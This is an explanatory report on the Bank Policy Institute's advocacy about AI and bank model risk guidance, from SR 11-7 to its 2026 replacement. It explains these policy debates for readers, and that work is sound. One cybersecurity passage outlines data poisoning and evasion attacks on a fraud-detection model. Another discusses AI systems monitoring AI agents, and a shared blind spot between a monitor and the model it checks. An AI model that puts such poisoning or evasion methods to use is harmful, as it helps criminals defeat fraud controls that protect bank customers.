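# The Bank Policy Institute's advocacy on AI model risk and financial AI rules

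## The Bank Policy Institute and how US regulators oversee bank models

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI) is a research and advocacy group in Washington that represents large banks operating in the United States. It lobbies Congress and bank regulators, and it publishes research supporting its positions. It has addressed artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2020. Banks use AI to catch fraud, answer customers, watch for money laundering and judge loan applications. For years, US regulators oversaw much of this through SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter that predates most of the technology. The letter covers model risk, meaning the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. BPI eventually called for the letter's repeal, and regulators replaced it in April 2026.

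### Origins, members and money

BPI was formed on 16 July 2018, when the Clearing House Association and the Financial Services Roundtable completed their merger, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FSR, Clearing House Association Combine to Form Bank Policy Institute* (2018). The Clearing House Association wrote comment letters and long technical posts on subjects such as capital rules and stress tests, mostly for regulators. The Roundtable had a political action committee, which is a fund for campaign donations, and was led by a former governor, but its standing in Washington had slipped. The chief executives of the biggest banks pushed for the merger, according to American Banker's *Trade group merger underscores big banks' lobbying shift*, which predicted that the new group would rely more on detailed research than on donations.

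Greg Baer, who ran the Clearing House Association, became chief executive of the Bank Policy Institute (BPI) and still held the job in February 2026. Columbia SIPA's *Conference Speakers* (2026) lists his earlier senior legal posts at JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. In a founding essay for BPI, Baer adopted a journalist's description of the old Clearing House Association as "the industry's expert witness". He wrote that everyone in a courtroom knows whose side an expert witness is on but still judges the testimony on its merits, which is also a sensible way to read BPI's papers.

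BPI had 48 members at its launch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big banks launch new trade group*. They included Bank of America, Wells Fargo, large regional banks and the US arms of foreign banks such as HSBC. In *Testimony of Sarah Flowers*, Flowers (2025) told a House subcommittee that BPI had the support of banks with more than $100 billion in US assets, which together employ nearly two million Americans and make half of the country's small business loans. Court (2026) gave the same asset threshold in *Testimony of John Court*. Small community banks fall far below it and have their own associations.

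For tax purposes, BPI is a business league, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. It took in $35.3 million in 2024 and spent $34.1 million, according to ProPublica's *Bank Policy Institute*. Its 2022 filing, as published by Cause IQ, shows no grants or contributions and lists $29.6 million of its $30.5 million in revenue under "program services". Trade associations normally report members' dues on that line, so its member banks almost certainly provide nearly all of its funding. The same filing names the chief executives of Wells Fargo and U.S. Bancorp among BPI's unpaid leadership.

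BPI's technology division, BITS, is much older than BPI. The Bankers Roundtable, the forerunner of the Financial Services Roundtable, set it up in 1996 as the Banking Industry Technology Secretariat. American Banker's *Acting Chief Is Named for Banking Technology Secretariat* reported that it was meant to keep banks in control of payment systems as technology changed. The bankers were worried about Microsoft, the software company Intuit and other nonbanks, according to American Banker's *Roundtable Mounting Defense of Banks' Role*. A nonbank is a lender or financial technology firm that has no bank charter and is therefore not subject to regular bank examination. BPI still raises competition from such firms in its arguments about AI.

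BITS became part of BPI through the merger, and its name now stands for Business, Innovation, Technology and Security. It brings bank executives together with regulators and technology firms to work on fraud and cybersecurity. *Testimony of Christopher F. Feeney* (Feeney, 2018) describes a typical project, in which BITS helped write a common cybersecurity framework called the Sector Profile. Banks faced dozens of overlapping cybersecurity requirements from different agencies, and BITS hoped all of those agencies would accept the framework.

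### How BPI reaches regulators

Much of BPI's work on AI consists of comment letters responding to agencies' public requests for views. BPI also uses white papers to raise subjects before any agency has asked about them, as it did in 2020 with a paper on AI regulation written with the law firm Covington & Burling. Its officers testify before Congress, which oversees the agencies and can pressure them.

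Petitions are rarer and can matter more. A petition for rulemaking is a formal request that an agency adopt, amend or repeal a rule. Flowers credits a BPI petition with prompting the banking agencies' rule on the role of supervisory guidance. Those agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

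### Statutes, rules, guidance and the examiner

Congress has passed a statute that lets the banking agencies order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices. Statutes also let the agencies write rules, which bind banks as law. The agencies usually publish a draft and consider comments on it before they adopt a rule. Some rules cover models directly. For example, certain large banks must validate the models they use to calculate their required capital.

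Supervisory guidance states the practices an agency expects but lacks the force of law. SR 11-7 was guidance of this kind. A request for information (RFI) is weaker still, since it only gathers facts and views and creates no duties. Five federal agencies issued an RFI on AI in March 2021, and BPI replied that June with the letter *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

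On paper, then, a bank could decline to follow SR 11-7, but in practice an examiner could make that difficult. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank prices loans with a model that only its builders have checked. No rule covers that model, but the examiner judges the bank's practice deficient against the guidance and issues a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential finding that the bank must correct. The bank then has to write a plan for fixing the problem and assign senior managers to it.

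Flowers points out that no statute specifically authorises MRAs. They have force because a bank that does nothing may face an enforcement action for unsafe practices or a lower supervisory rating. Examiners score each bank from 1 to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor score can raise the bank's deposit insurance costs, limit its access to central bank loans and stop it from buying another bank. Flowers calls this a "shadow enforcement regime" and argues that banks have no real right of appeal.

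That account comes from an interested party. Outsiders cannot count how many MRAs rested on SR 11-7, because examinations are confidential, but the agencies' own documents support the basic mechanism. The Federal Reserve addressed the cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), to the officers in charge of supervision at its regional banks. In its handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), the OCC reprints the guidance in boxes and tells examiners to "identify deficient practices" and follow up. About half of the handbook's hundred-odd pages are examination procedures and questionnaires. Even BPI, in its 2021 letter, describes what the guidance "requires" banks to do, while noting that the guidance lacks the force of law.

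There is a reasonable case for supervising banks through guidance and private findings. Banks can learn from guidance what examiners will look for, and a bank that receives a private finding can fix a weakness before losing money or alarming its depositors. BPI objects that the agencies get the effect of a rule without having to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result.

### What SR 11-7 covered

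The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 4 April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, the independent checking that a model is sound and works as intended. The 2011 guidance expanded this to cover every stage of a model's life.

It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input component that supplies data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that presents the estimates in a form the business can use. The inputs may be partly or wholly expert judgement, as long as the output is quantitative.

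A spreadsheet that adds up branch deposits is not a model, because its answer is certain. An AI program that gives each payment a fraud score plainly fits the definition, but a chatbot that produces text may not. The OCC told examiners that some AI may count as a model, and that controls should match the risk of the job the AI does whether or not it counts as one.

The guidance describes two ways models cause harm. A model may be wrong because of bad data, faulty theory or a coding error, or it may be sound but misused. For example, a model of mortgage defaults built on a decade of rising house prices can mislead badly once prices fall. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided the work of managing both risks into three parts.

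- **Development, implementation and use.** Developers state the model's purpose, justify its design and data, test it under varied conditions and write all of this down.
- **Validation.** Independent staff assess whether the design makes sense, monitor the model once it is running, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. The bank reviews every model at least once a year.
- **Governance.** The board and senior managers set policy and assign responsibility. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, and internal auditors check that the whole system works.

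"Effective challenge" applies to all three. The agencies used the term to mean critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need incentives to find fault, which are stronger when they did not build the model. They also need the competence to understand it and enough influence that managers act on their findings.

The other main principle is materiality. Rigour should increase with a model's complexity and the damage its failure could do, so a community bank with a few simple models could do far less than a global bank. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds, so banks and examiners had to agree on how much rigour was enough. Much of the later argument over SR 11-7 arose from this lack of thresholds.

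### A worked example: the card-fraud detector

A hypothetical bank's customers make one million card payments a day, about 1,000 of them fraudulent. The bank has relied on fixed rules, such as stopping any large purchase from a new country, but now wants a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data by itself. The Bank Policy Institute gave the usual reason for using such a model in its 2021 letter: fraud now changes in ways that are hard to detect with fixed rules, and a model can identify payments that do not fit a customer's past behaviour.

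During development, the developers write down the model's purpose, which is to score every payment from 0 to 100 and hold those above 90. They gather two years of payments, with a record of which ones customers later disputed, and give the model 300 inputs, such as the amount, the merchant and the distance from the last purchase. They then test it on payments that were not used to train it, counting the disputed payments it catches and its false alarms. Plain accuracy would be useless as a measure, because a model that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

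| | Frauds caught per day | Genuine payments held per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 600 | 6,000 | 1 in 11 |
| New model | 800 | 4,000 | 1 in 6 |

The new model is clearly better, but documenting it is harder. The developers can describe the algorithm completely but may still be unable to explain why one payment scored 94. The OCC put this problem, explainability, first among four key risks of AI in testimony to Congress in May 2022, according to Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*. One of the 300 inputs is a score that an outside vendor assigns to the customer's phone. The vendor keeps the formula secret, so the developers must document a component they cannot inspect. If the model is to retrain itself every night, they must describe and test the retraining procedure as well as the initial model.

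During validation, a separate team looks for faults in the model. With an older statistical model, the team could see how much weight each input carried. With this one, it has to change inputs slightly and watch how the score responds. If a $499 purchase scores 40 and the same purchase at $501 scores 92, something in the model is unstable. Inputs also interact, and 300 inputs make 44,850 pairs, so the team can test only a selection. It also runs the model on months of data that the developers did not use and compares the results with those from the old rules. These results apply to the version tested, and a model that retrains nightly will have changed before the team finishes its report.

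The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that banks may lack access to the code behind the vendor's score and may have to rely more on this kind of outside testing. They still expected the vendor to provide evidence of how it built and tested the product, and the bank to check whether the customers in the vendor's data resemble its own. A vendor that regards its training data as a trade secret may refuse to share it. The bank can then rely on its own tests, limit how it uses the score, or buy from another vendor.

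**Approval.** Suppose the validators find that the model holds genuine payments by customers travelling abroad five times as often as other genuine payments. They don't know why, so it is hard to judge how long a repair will take, and the card business wants to launch before Christmas. Under SR 11-7, the bank's risk-control staff should have the authority to reject the model or approve it with limits. In this case, they could approve it on the condition that, for foreign purchases, it only triggers a text message to the customer until the developers fix the fault. The bank then enters the model in its inventory with that restriction, a named owner and the date of the next review. The bank also needs a fallback in case the vendor withdraws its score.

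The guidance calls for banks to validate material changes before a new version of a model goes into use, but it doesn't define how large a change must be to count as material. The bank can't fully validate a retrained model every night. If it treats no single night's change as material, though, the model could drift far from the approved version within months. One option is to approve the retraining procedure together with automatic limits, so that a new version goes live only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test payments. In its 2021 letter, the Bank Policy Institute listed "dynamic updating", its term for this kind of continual change, among the risks that banks were already managing under SR 11-7's principles.

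Once the model is live, staff monitor how many frauds it catches and how often investigators overrule it, since frequent overrides suggest that it needs rebuilding. But the evidence arrives late. If customers take six weeks to dispute a payment, a model that retrains nightly will have gone through about 42 versions before the bank can fully judge the first. The bank may never learn whether the payments it blocked were genuine.

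Suppose the catch rate falls from 80 to 65 percent in March. Criminals may have changed their methods, retraining may have gone wrong, or the vendor may have altered its phone score. The bank can check whether retraining caused the drop by running an older version of the model on the same payments. To check whether the phone score caused it, the bank needs the vendor to tell it when the formula changed.

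## The case against AI-specific rules, and its application to vendors, cybersecurity and fraud

The hypothetical bank with the card-fraud detector relied on general guidance about models, and no rule applied to the detector specifically because it was AI. BPI wants regulators to treat all AI used by banks this way. It has held that position since before chatbots became common, although its reasons have changed.

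### The 2021 argument

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI) argued against AI-specific rules in its 2021 letter to the three banking agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the National Credit Union Administration, calling AI "a technology like any other". Banks already have legal duties on fair lending, privacy and data security, and examiners already review how they manage models and vendors. These duties and reviews apply whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model does the work.

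BPI expected a separate AI rule to do harm. AI is hard to define and keeps changing, so detailed technical requirements would soon be out of date. Banks also use it for very different jobs, from spotting phishing emails to drafting reports of suspicious transactions, and a single rule would suit few of them. BPI asked regulators to focus on what AI is used for instead of the technique. An AI tool that picks which web page a customer sees deserves about as much scrutiny as any other marketing tool, while one that helps decide on loans deserves much more. BPI complained that examiners tended to assume anything labelled "AI" was risky.

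It also wanted regulators to compare AI with whatever the AI replaces. It gave the example of a program that might detect cancer more accurately than doctors, but without an explanation of how it does so, and said that ignoring the program's results would be a lost opportunity. Similarly, the card-fraud detector missed fewer frauds and raised fewer false alarms than the old rules, so a regulator who considered only the lack of explanation for its scores would have kept the worse system.

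This is the most persuasive part of the letter, but the comparison requires good figures for both systems, which a bank may lack for months after launch. It also covers only one bank at a time. If fifty banks replace their separate sets of rules with the same vendor's model, each may be better off by its own measure, but a single fault can then affect all of them on the same day.

BPI was less neutral about technology than it argued regulators should be. It asked the agencies to consider ways to encourage AI in cybersecurity and to encourage models that retrain themselves. It also suggested safe harbours, meaning protection from penalties, for banks trying out new kinds of data. But BPI left open the possibility of changing its position on AI-specific rules. It said its members did not "currently" see any AI risk that existing controls couldn't handle, and it proposed regular talks on whether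 some AI models needed different treatment.

### The complaint about nonbanks

Nonbank lenders must obey the same fair lending laws as banks, but regulators don't regularly examine them or require them to follow the guidance on model risk. BPI argued in 2021 that this put the lenders' customers at risk. It asked the agencies to apply consistent standards for models and AI to banks and nonbanks.

The gap is real, but the five agencies could not easily close it, because four of them supervise banks or credit unions and have little direct power over independent lenders. The fifth, the CFPB, can examine some of those lenders.

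Regulators could also create parity by loosening the rules for banks. In 2021, BPI asked for tighter oversight of nonbanks, but its emphasis has since shifted. In July 2026, it wrote to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial regulators, together with the Institute of International Bankers, which represents the US operations of foreign banks. The two groups urged regulators to avoid "restrictive, bank-specific requirements" that would put banks at a disadvantage, but still wanted comparable standards for comparable risks (Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, 2026). They added that if regulators believed AI threatened the wider system, any new rules should cover critical infrastructure in general.

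### Generative AI and the 2024 letters

Generative AI, which produces new text, code or images, did not change BPI's case at first. *Banking and business groups urge restraint on AI regulation* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that in July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, BPI told the Biden administration that existing banking regulation provided "a comprehensive framework" for AI. BPI copied that sentence word for word from its 2021 letter.

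The Bank Policy Institute (2024) discussed generative AI in more detail in *Navigating Artificial Intelligence in Banking*, a paper from April 2024. It acknowledged that generative AI can "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, and explained why banks find such models hard to check. A large language model accepts almost any input, so nobody can test every input it might receive. Its training data may vary in quality, and the vendor may refuse to disclose what it was.

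BPI proposed making up for weak validation with other controls. People can review the model's outputs, "red teams" can attack the model to find its faults, and a bank can use a smaller model trained on its own data. BPI also supported the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By this point, BPI was mainly arguing that the existing system could accommodate generative AI, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI raises no new problems.

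Two months later, the U.S. Treasury (2024) issued an RFI on AI in finance, asking for views from companies, consumer advocates, academics and others by 12 August. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) replied on the last day with *BPI Comments on the Uses, Opportunities and Risks of AI*, which repeated that AI models should not face heavier burdens than older ones "merely because they are characterized as such". Its main addition was to identify risks and other considerations specific to generative AI, whereas the 2021 letter had discussed AI as a single category.

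BPI also objected to basing regulation on a broad definition of AI. Treasury's definition, taken from a federal statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. BPI considered this a fair description of modern AI, but warned that rules for "any and all AI (however defined)" would be counterproductive because the definition covers tools with very different uses and risks. A decades-old credit-scoring formula arguably fits it, although BPI had said in 2021 that such statistical methods are not usually considered AI.

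The objection works well against a rule that treats everything it defines as AI the same way, but much less well against a law that defines AI broadly but places duties only on certain uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. Such a law would still be about AI, but it would base its requirements on how AI is used, as BPI recommends.

### What consumer groups said and what Treasury concluded

Consumer groups raised the opposite concern in response to the same RFI. In its *Letter to the Regulators* (2024), Americans for Financial Reform accepted that AI could transform finance but argued that weak oversight could amplify discrimination in credit markets, raise costs for consumers and make credit harder to get.

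The reply from the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact (2024), two left-leaning policy groups, starts from existing law, as BPI's does. BPI argued that current rules already cover AI, so agencies need not write more. The two groups had published a report that June on how agencies could take further action on AI under statutes already in force. Both positions can be right about the law, since Congress may have given agencies enough power even if they have not yet used it.

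Treasury received 103 letters. In *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, the department's report on the letters, Jensen and Laxton (2024) wrote that respondents largely supported existing laws and guidance, but that these might need strengthening as AI spread. Some respondents wanted regulators to approve customer-facing AI before its launch. Others wanted a ban on using poorly explained models where they affect consumers.

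Treasury endorsed neither idea. It recommended further study of gaps in the rules, clearer expectations from regulators and more information sharing. It took up BPI's complaint about nonbanks, suggesting that agencies consider how to hold all firms to consistent standards. On consumer protection, it left open whether existing statutes do enough to let people understand, control and correct the data firms hold about them. Treasury also advised firms to check each AI use against existing law before deploying it. The report created no new duties, and the administration that issued it left office the following month.

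### The position in 2026

In their letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank Policy Institute (BPI) and the Institute of International Bankers still asked for risk-based oversight and opposed AI-specific checklists. They emphasized the danger of adopting AI too slowly, especially to defend against fraud and cyberattacks, much more than BPI had in 2021.

Their view of human oversight had also changed. In 2021 BPI assured regulators that people were involved in all aspects of decisions and that AI would very rarely decide on its own. By 2026 banks were using agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, and the two groups cautioned against prescriptive requirements for human oversight. They wrote that banks often use AI to monitor AI agents because software can check every action in near real time, while people check only samples. They said this had proved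 more accurate than human review in some settings.

The advantage in coverage is plausible, but the groups gave no accuracy figures. A monitoring model may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, particularly if both come from the same developer. The groups did describe safeguards for more independent agents, saying that banks specify where a person must approve an action and how staff can shut the agent down.

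One US regulator has since adopted much of BPI's reasoning. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the current administration calls "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks may classify each use by its possible consequences, the independence they give the system and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. The OCC (2026) still needed a document specifically about AI to explain this, with sections on vendors, cybersecurity and testing, so BPI's principle does not remove the need for advice on what is different about AI.

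### Vendors

The card-fraud detector used a phone score whose formula the vendor kept secret. In its 2021 letter, the Bank Policy Institute listed five problems with AI that banks buy from outside:

- Vendors vary in how well they develop, test and govern their models.
- They may hide the algorithm and source code.
- They may supply only the model's output, which makes it hard to decide how far the bank's own controls should reach.
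- They may supply too little data for the bank to monitor the model.
- Their products may contain models from other companies, which the bank can't see.

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI) thought banks could cope with AI vendors by writing testing requirements into contracts, running their own tests and preparing a fallback. Banks could also turn down secretive vendors, since there were "now many AI vendors" to choose from. That last option has since become less realistic. In its April 2024 paper, BPI reported that only a few companies, such as OpenAI and Google, offered the most sophisticated language models, and that heavy demand left banks with little bargaining power. An outage at one supplier could affect many banks at once. By July 2026, BPI and its co-author were telling the Financial Stability Board that replacing an AI vendor might sometimes not be viable. A substitute model can behave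 differently and have its own biases.

In 2021, BPI proposed that regulators and banks list common, low-risk vendor products that would need less validation or a single standardised review. Its examples were text recognition for scanning standard forms, fingerprint checks for phone logins, machine translation, and software that reads web pages aloud. BPI argued that these products are so widespread that each bank gains almost nothing by repeating the same rigorous tests.

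Sharing the work makes sense, but a list of low-risk products fits awkwardly with BPI's rule that oversight should depend on how a tool is used. Text recognition is harmless when it files a change of address, but if it misreads a salary on a loan application, the customer may lose the loan. Fingerprint checks are also an odd choice for the list, because a faulty one could let a thief into an account.

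The banking agencies issued joint guidance on vendors in June 2023, covering the relationship from planning to termination. In its October 2021 comment on the draft, BPI recommended that banks focus on how well a vendor manages its own suppliers rather than investigate every company further down the chain.

In the final version, the agencies accepted that a bank may not get all the information it wants or may lack negotiating power. Such a bank should record what it doesn't know and understand the resulting risk. It can then add controls, find another vendor, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other banks. As BPI pointed out in 2024, some of these options are more limited when few companies make the product. The agencies may rewrite the guidance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that the Fed was working to "update and simplify"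 it.

BPI also wants regulators to deal with vendors directly. The Bank Service Company Act lets the banking agencies examine certain firms that provide services to banks, and in 2026 BPI asked regulators to use such powers to promote more controls and openness among AI suppliers. Jensen and Laxton had gone further, repeating a call for Congress to ensure that agencies have adequate powers over these firms. BPI accepts that banks remain accountable for the AI they use, but says they should not have to see or control every component. If regulators agree, someone else will have to check the parts that banks can't see, and BPI supports a "shared responsibility model" that would divide this work among banks, AI developers and cloud companies.

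One way to get more information out of vendors is a standard "nutrition label", like the one on packaged food. Treasury committed to exploring the idea in March 2024 and recommended further work that December. In March 2026, BPI and the American Bankers Association proposed a version for AI agents to a NIST centre on AI standards. It would contain "a standard baseline set of information" for all agents and an extra layer for riskier or more complex ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

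According to *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, the label would describe an agent's purpose, the data it depends on and its safeguards without exposing sensitive details. The associations also asked for model designs and practice guides to help banks establish which automated system is acting, what it is allowed to do and what records exist if something goes wrong.

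Other versions cover data. One, from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry security group, describes data and where it came from. *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, September 2026) reported that this scheme was "starting to take off".

A label showing when the phone score last changed would have helped the hypothetical bank explain its falling catch rate. But the March proposal is voluntary, and a vendor with few competitors has little reason to disclose anything embarrassing. Someone would also need to check that the labels are accurate.

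BPI seems more willing to accept AI-specific requirements when they fall on suppliers. Its 2026 letter cited a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, as an example of how to divide duties sensibly. The law requires developers of certain automated decision systems to describe their training data and known limitations to the companies that use them.

### Cybersecurity and fraud

In 2021, BPI told the five agencies that AI's cybersecurity risks were "not currently unique or pronounced" and called for no special treatment. The claim covers both attacks on a bank's own AI and attacks by criminals who use AI.

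BPI described four kinds of attack on a bank's AI. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Against the card-fraud detector, criminals might make hundreds of small purchases with stolen cards, hoping that customers don't notice and the model learns to treat the pattern as normal. In an evasion attack, they would adjust a payment until it scores below 90. In the other two, they might query a model repeatedly to extract private training data or to copy the model. BPI called these threats "not specific to AI models", but it is hard to accept that this is true of all four, because criminals can evade a fixed rule but can't poison training data it doesn't have.

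BPI's claim about attacks by criminals who use AI was more reasonable when BPI made it, before the threat grew. BPI noted then that some hackers already used AI and that banks might eventually need broader defences. Respondents to Treasury's 2024 RFI reported that criminals were using faked images to defeat identity checks and AI-written messages to deceive bank staff and customers. They recommended stronger digital identification, such as passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key held on the user's device.

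By 2026 BPI had stopped playing down the risk. BPI and the Institute of International Bankers wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find weaknesses in software, "accelerate the pace of cyber operations". They quoted Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, who said Mythos had shown it could find previously undetectable flaws in widely used systems. They also cited a 2 June executive order directing the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate to find such flaws and distribute fixes.

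BPI's conclusion barely changed between 2021 and 2026. It first opposed special rules because, it argued, the risk was ordinary, and later opposed rigid rules because the risk was changing so fast that banks needed freedom to respond. Both arguments can be sound, but BPI's preference for flexibility evidently does not depend on how dangerous AI is. The 2026 argument has some practical support. The two groups gave the example of micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small sealed zones so that an intruder can't move around. It takes a lot of work in a large network and can accidentally open gaps, so they asked regulators to specify the result and let banks choose the method.

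BPI applies the same reasoning to fraud. Criminals adopt new tools quickly, and BPI has argued since at least 2024 that banks may need AI to stop AI-driven crime. In October 2025, it warned the White House that outdated supervision was delaying such AI tools, according to *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

Fraud tools can also hurt honest customers. BPI acknowledged in 2021 that AI might reject payments or freeze accounts with "limited transparency into the decision". One respondent to Treasury's RFI said imprecise AI models for detecting suspicious activity had already led banks to close more accounts improperly. The respondent added that banks had no appeals process and were not required to return frozen money promptly.

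Account closures are a difficult case for the claim that existing law covers AI's uses. A lender must give reasons when it refuses a loan, but a bank often doesn't have to give any when it closes a deposit account. This gap exists whether a person or a model makes the decision, so regulators could address it with a rule on account closures that doesn't mention AI. That rule would fit BPI's principle, though it would give banks a new obligation.

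## The campaign to change the model risk guidance

BPI opposed new AI rules partly by arguing that existing oversight was adequate. For banks' models, that oversight came mainly from the model risk guidance, SR 11-7. BPI defended the guidance in 2021, but by 2025 it wanted the guidance repealed. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance that doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

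### From flexibility to repeal

In its 2021 letter to the five agencies, BPI called SR 11-7 "flexible enough to cover risks related to AI" and asked only that examiners apply it flexibly. In April 2025, BPI called for its repeal in a piece titled "The Most Damaging Guidance in Banking".

BPI objected mainly to how examiners used the guidance. It said they enforced a set of principles as a checklist, so banks spent months reviewing tools that could do little damage. For example, if a program that sorts incoming emails by department makes a mistake, a clerk forwards the message. But a bank that put the program through the full process would still have to document its design, assign separate staff to validate it and add it to the model inventory. BPI also argued that delay is itself harmful, because a bank without current AI tools may miss fraud and money laundering.

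SR 11-7's materiality principle should have prevented this, but the guidance set no thresholds. It also told banks to use "a rigorous control process" for methods that fell outside its definition of a model. An examiner who took that process to mean the requirements of SR 11-7 itself could apply the guidance to almost anything.

Examinations are confidential, which makes BPI's account hard to check. Some of the delay may have been the banks' own doing. BPI said that examiners who don't appreciate AI's benefits can cause "hesitation, if not risk-aversion" across a bank, in a passage that it and the Institute of International Bankers later quoted. A bank might over-document an email sorter to avoid an argument with its examiner, even though nobody ordered it to.

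Generative AI had arrived since 2021, and BPI had explained in its April 2024 paper why large language models are hard to validate. The politics had also shifted. A February 2025 executive order directed agencies to repeal unlawful regulations and counted guidance documents as regulations. By the time BPI called for repeal two months later, the request had become far more realistic.

### The October 2025 letter to the White House

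In October 2025 BPI answered a request for information on AI regulation from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. This time its request was narrower than repeal. It asked the agencies to exclude AI from the model risk guidance unless a bank used it to calculate its regulatory capital or liquidity, the financial cushion and ready cash that rules require it to hold. *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* describes a milder request, in which BPI wanted low-risk and advisory tools not to be covered automatically and "adaptive controls" for generative and agentic AI.

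BPI's main technical argument was that the 2011 guidance was "not the appropriate framework under which to evaluate non-deterministic AI models", which can give different outputs for the same input. Validators traditionally test a model on cases with known answers. A chatbot that summarises the same complaint twice may write two different but acceptable summaries, so there is no single right answer to compare them with.

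That difficulty is real but smaller than BPI suggested, because a validator can run the same request a hundred times and count the unacceptable answers. BPI and its co-author wrote in July 2026 that banks now set performance measures for each use of generative AI and track results against them. This is close to the outcome testing and monitoring in SR 11-7, except that someone must first decide what counts as acceptable.

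The argument also doesn't justify the exclusion BPI requested. A typical machine-learning fraud detector gives the same payment the same score every time until the bank retrains it. A machine-learning model that approves loans can be just as consistent, and it is not low-risk, but BPI's proposal would have removed it from the guidance because it doesn't calculate capital or liquidity. A traditional statistical formula doing the same job would have remained covered. BPI had long argued that regulators should judge a tool by what it does, regardless of whether it is AI, but its proposal would have given banks a reason to choose AI to escape the guidance.

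In the same White House consultation, the Consumer Bankers Association shared BPI's complaint about examiners but did not want AI taken out of the guidance. In CBA (2025), the association complained that agencies interpreted the guidance inconsistently, which slowed the adoption of AI. It asked regulators to evaluate banks' adherence uniformly and to extend the guidance to nonbanks.

### Opposition inside the banks and support in Congress

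Some of the strongest resistance came from employees of large banks. Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with BPI's call for repeal and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models.

Their position makes sense given their work. In the earlier card-fraud example, validators wanted to restrict a model that the card business hoped to launch before Christmas. Validators in such a dispute can cite a federal document stating that the bank should give its reviewers the authority to say no. Without that document, they must rely on the bank's own policy, which the managers who want to launch the model can change. Sharma (2026), writing for an association of risk professionals, quoted the view that SR 11-7 "remains one of the few stable reference points for model governance".

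The executives also have a stake in the guidance, which helped create their departments and justifies their budgets. Risk.net's *From gatekeeper to coach* describes model risk teams as "grappling with resource cuts". But the executives are well placed to know what banks do when nobody requires a review, and their disagreement shows that BPI's campaign did not represent the views of everyone at its member banks.

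BPI found allies in Congress. In November 2025 a group of House Republicans urged the three banking agencies to rescind the guidance. They said examiners had forced banks to build "multi-stage bureaucracies" to validate tools with no financial consequence, and that customers bore the cost. They argued that most bank models outside financial reporting and capital adequacy pose no material financial risk and should not concern examiners. BPI had made a similar distinction a month earlier.

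The members also made a procedural argument. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit a rule to Congress before it takes effect. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under that act, but the agencies had never submitted it. The members wanted the agencies to seek public comment on any successor.

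### What SR 26-2 changed

The agencies issued the replacement in final form on 17 April 2026. Bankers knew that change was possible, but the timing seems to have shocked them. *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, a Risk.net article, quoted one model risk executive as saying that "nobody knows what to do". It also reported that banks welcomed the chance to decide which model reviews mattered most.

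The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, narrowed the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The agencies added the word "complex" and dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories. They expressly excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory. They also redefined model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text covered adverse consequences of any kind. A model that harms customers without costing the bank money therefore fits less easily within the new guidance.

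The guidance now defines materiality more definitely, by a model's exposure and purpose together. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio involved. As for purpose, a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk generally ranks higher than one that does neither. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than keep track of it and watch for changes that would make it material. The email sorter, if it counts as a model at all, would be immaterial.

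The agencies no longer expect a yearly review. Under the updated guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use if the bank limits or closely monitors that use. The OCC had already told community banks in an earlier bulletin that they did not have to validate models every year, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

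The new text is more accommodating towards machine learning. Where validators can't easily assess a model's theory, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The agencies kept the principle of "effective challenge" and still expect banks to validate vendor products.

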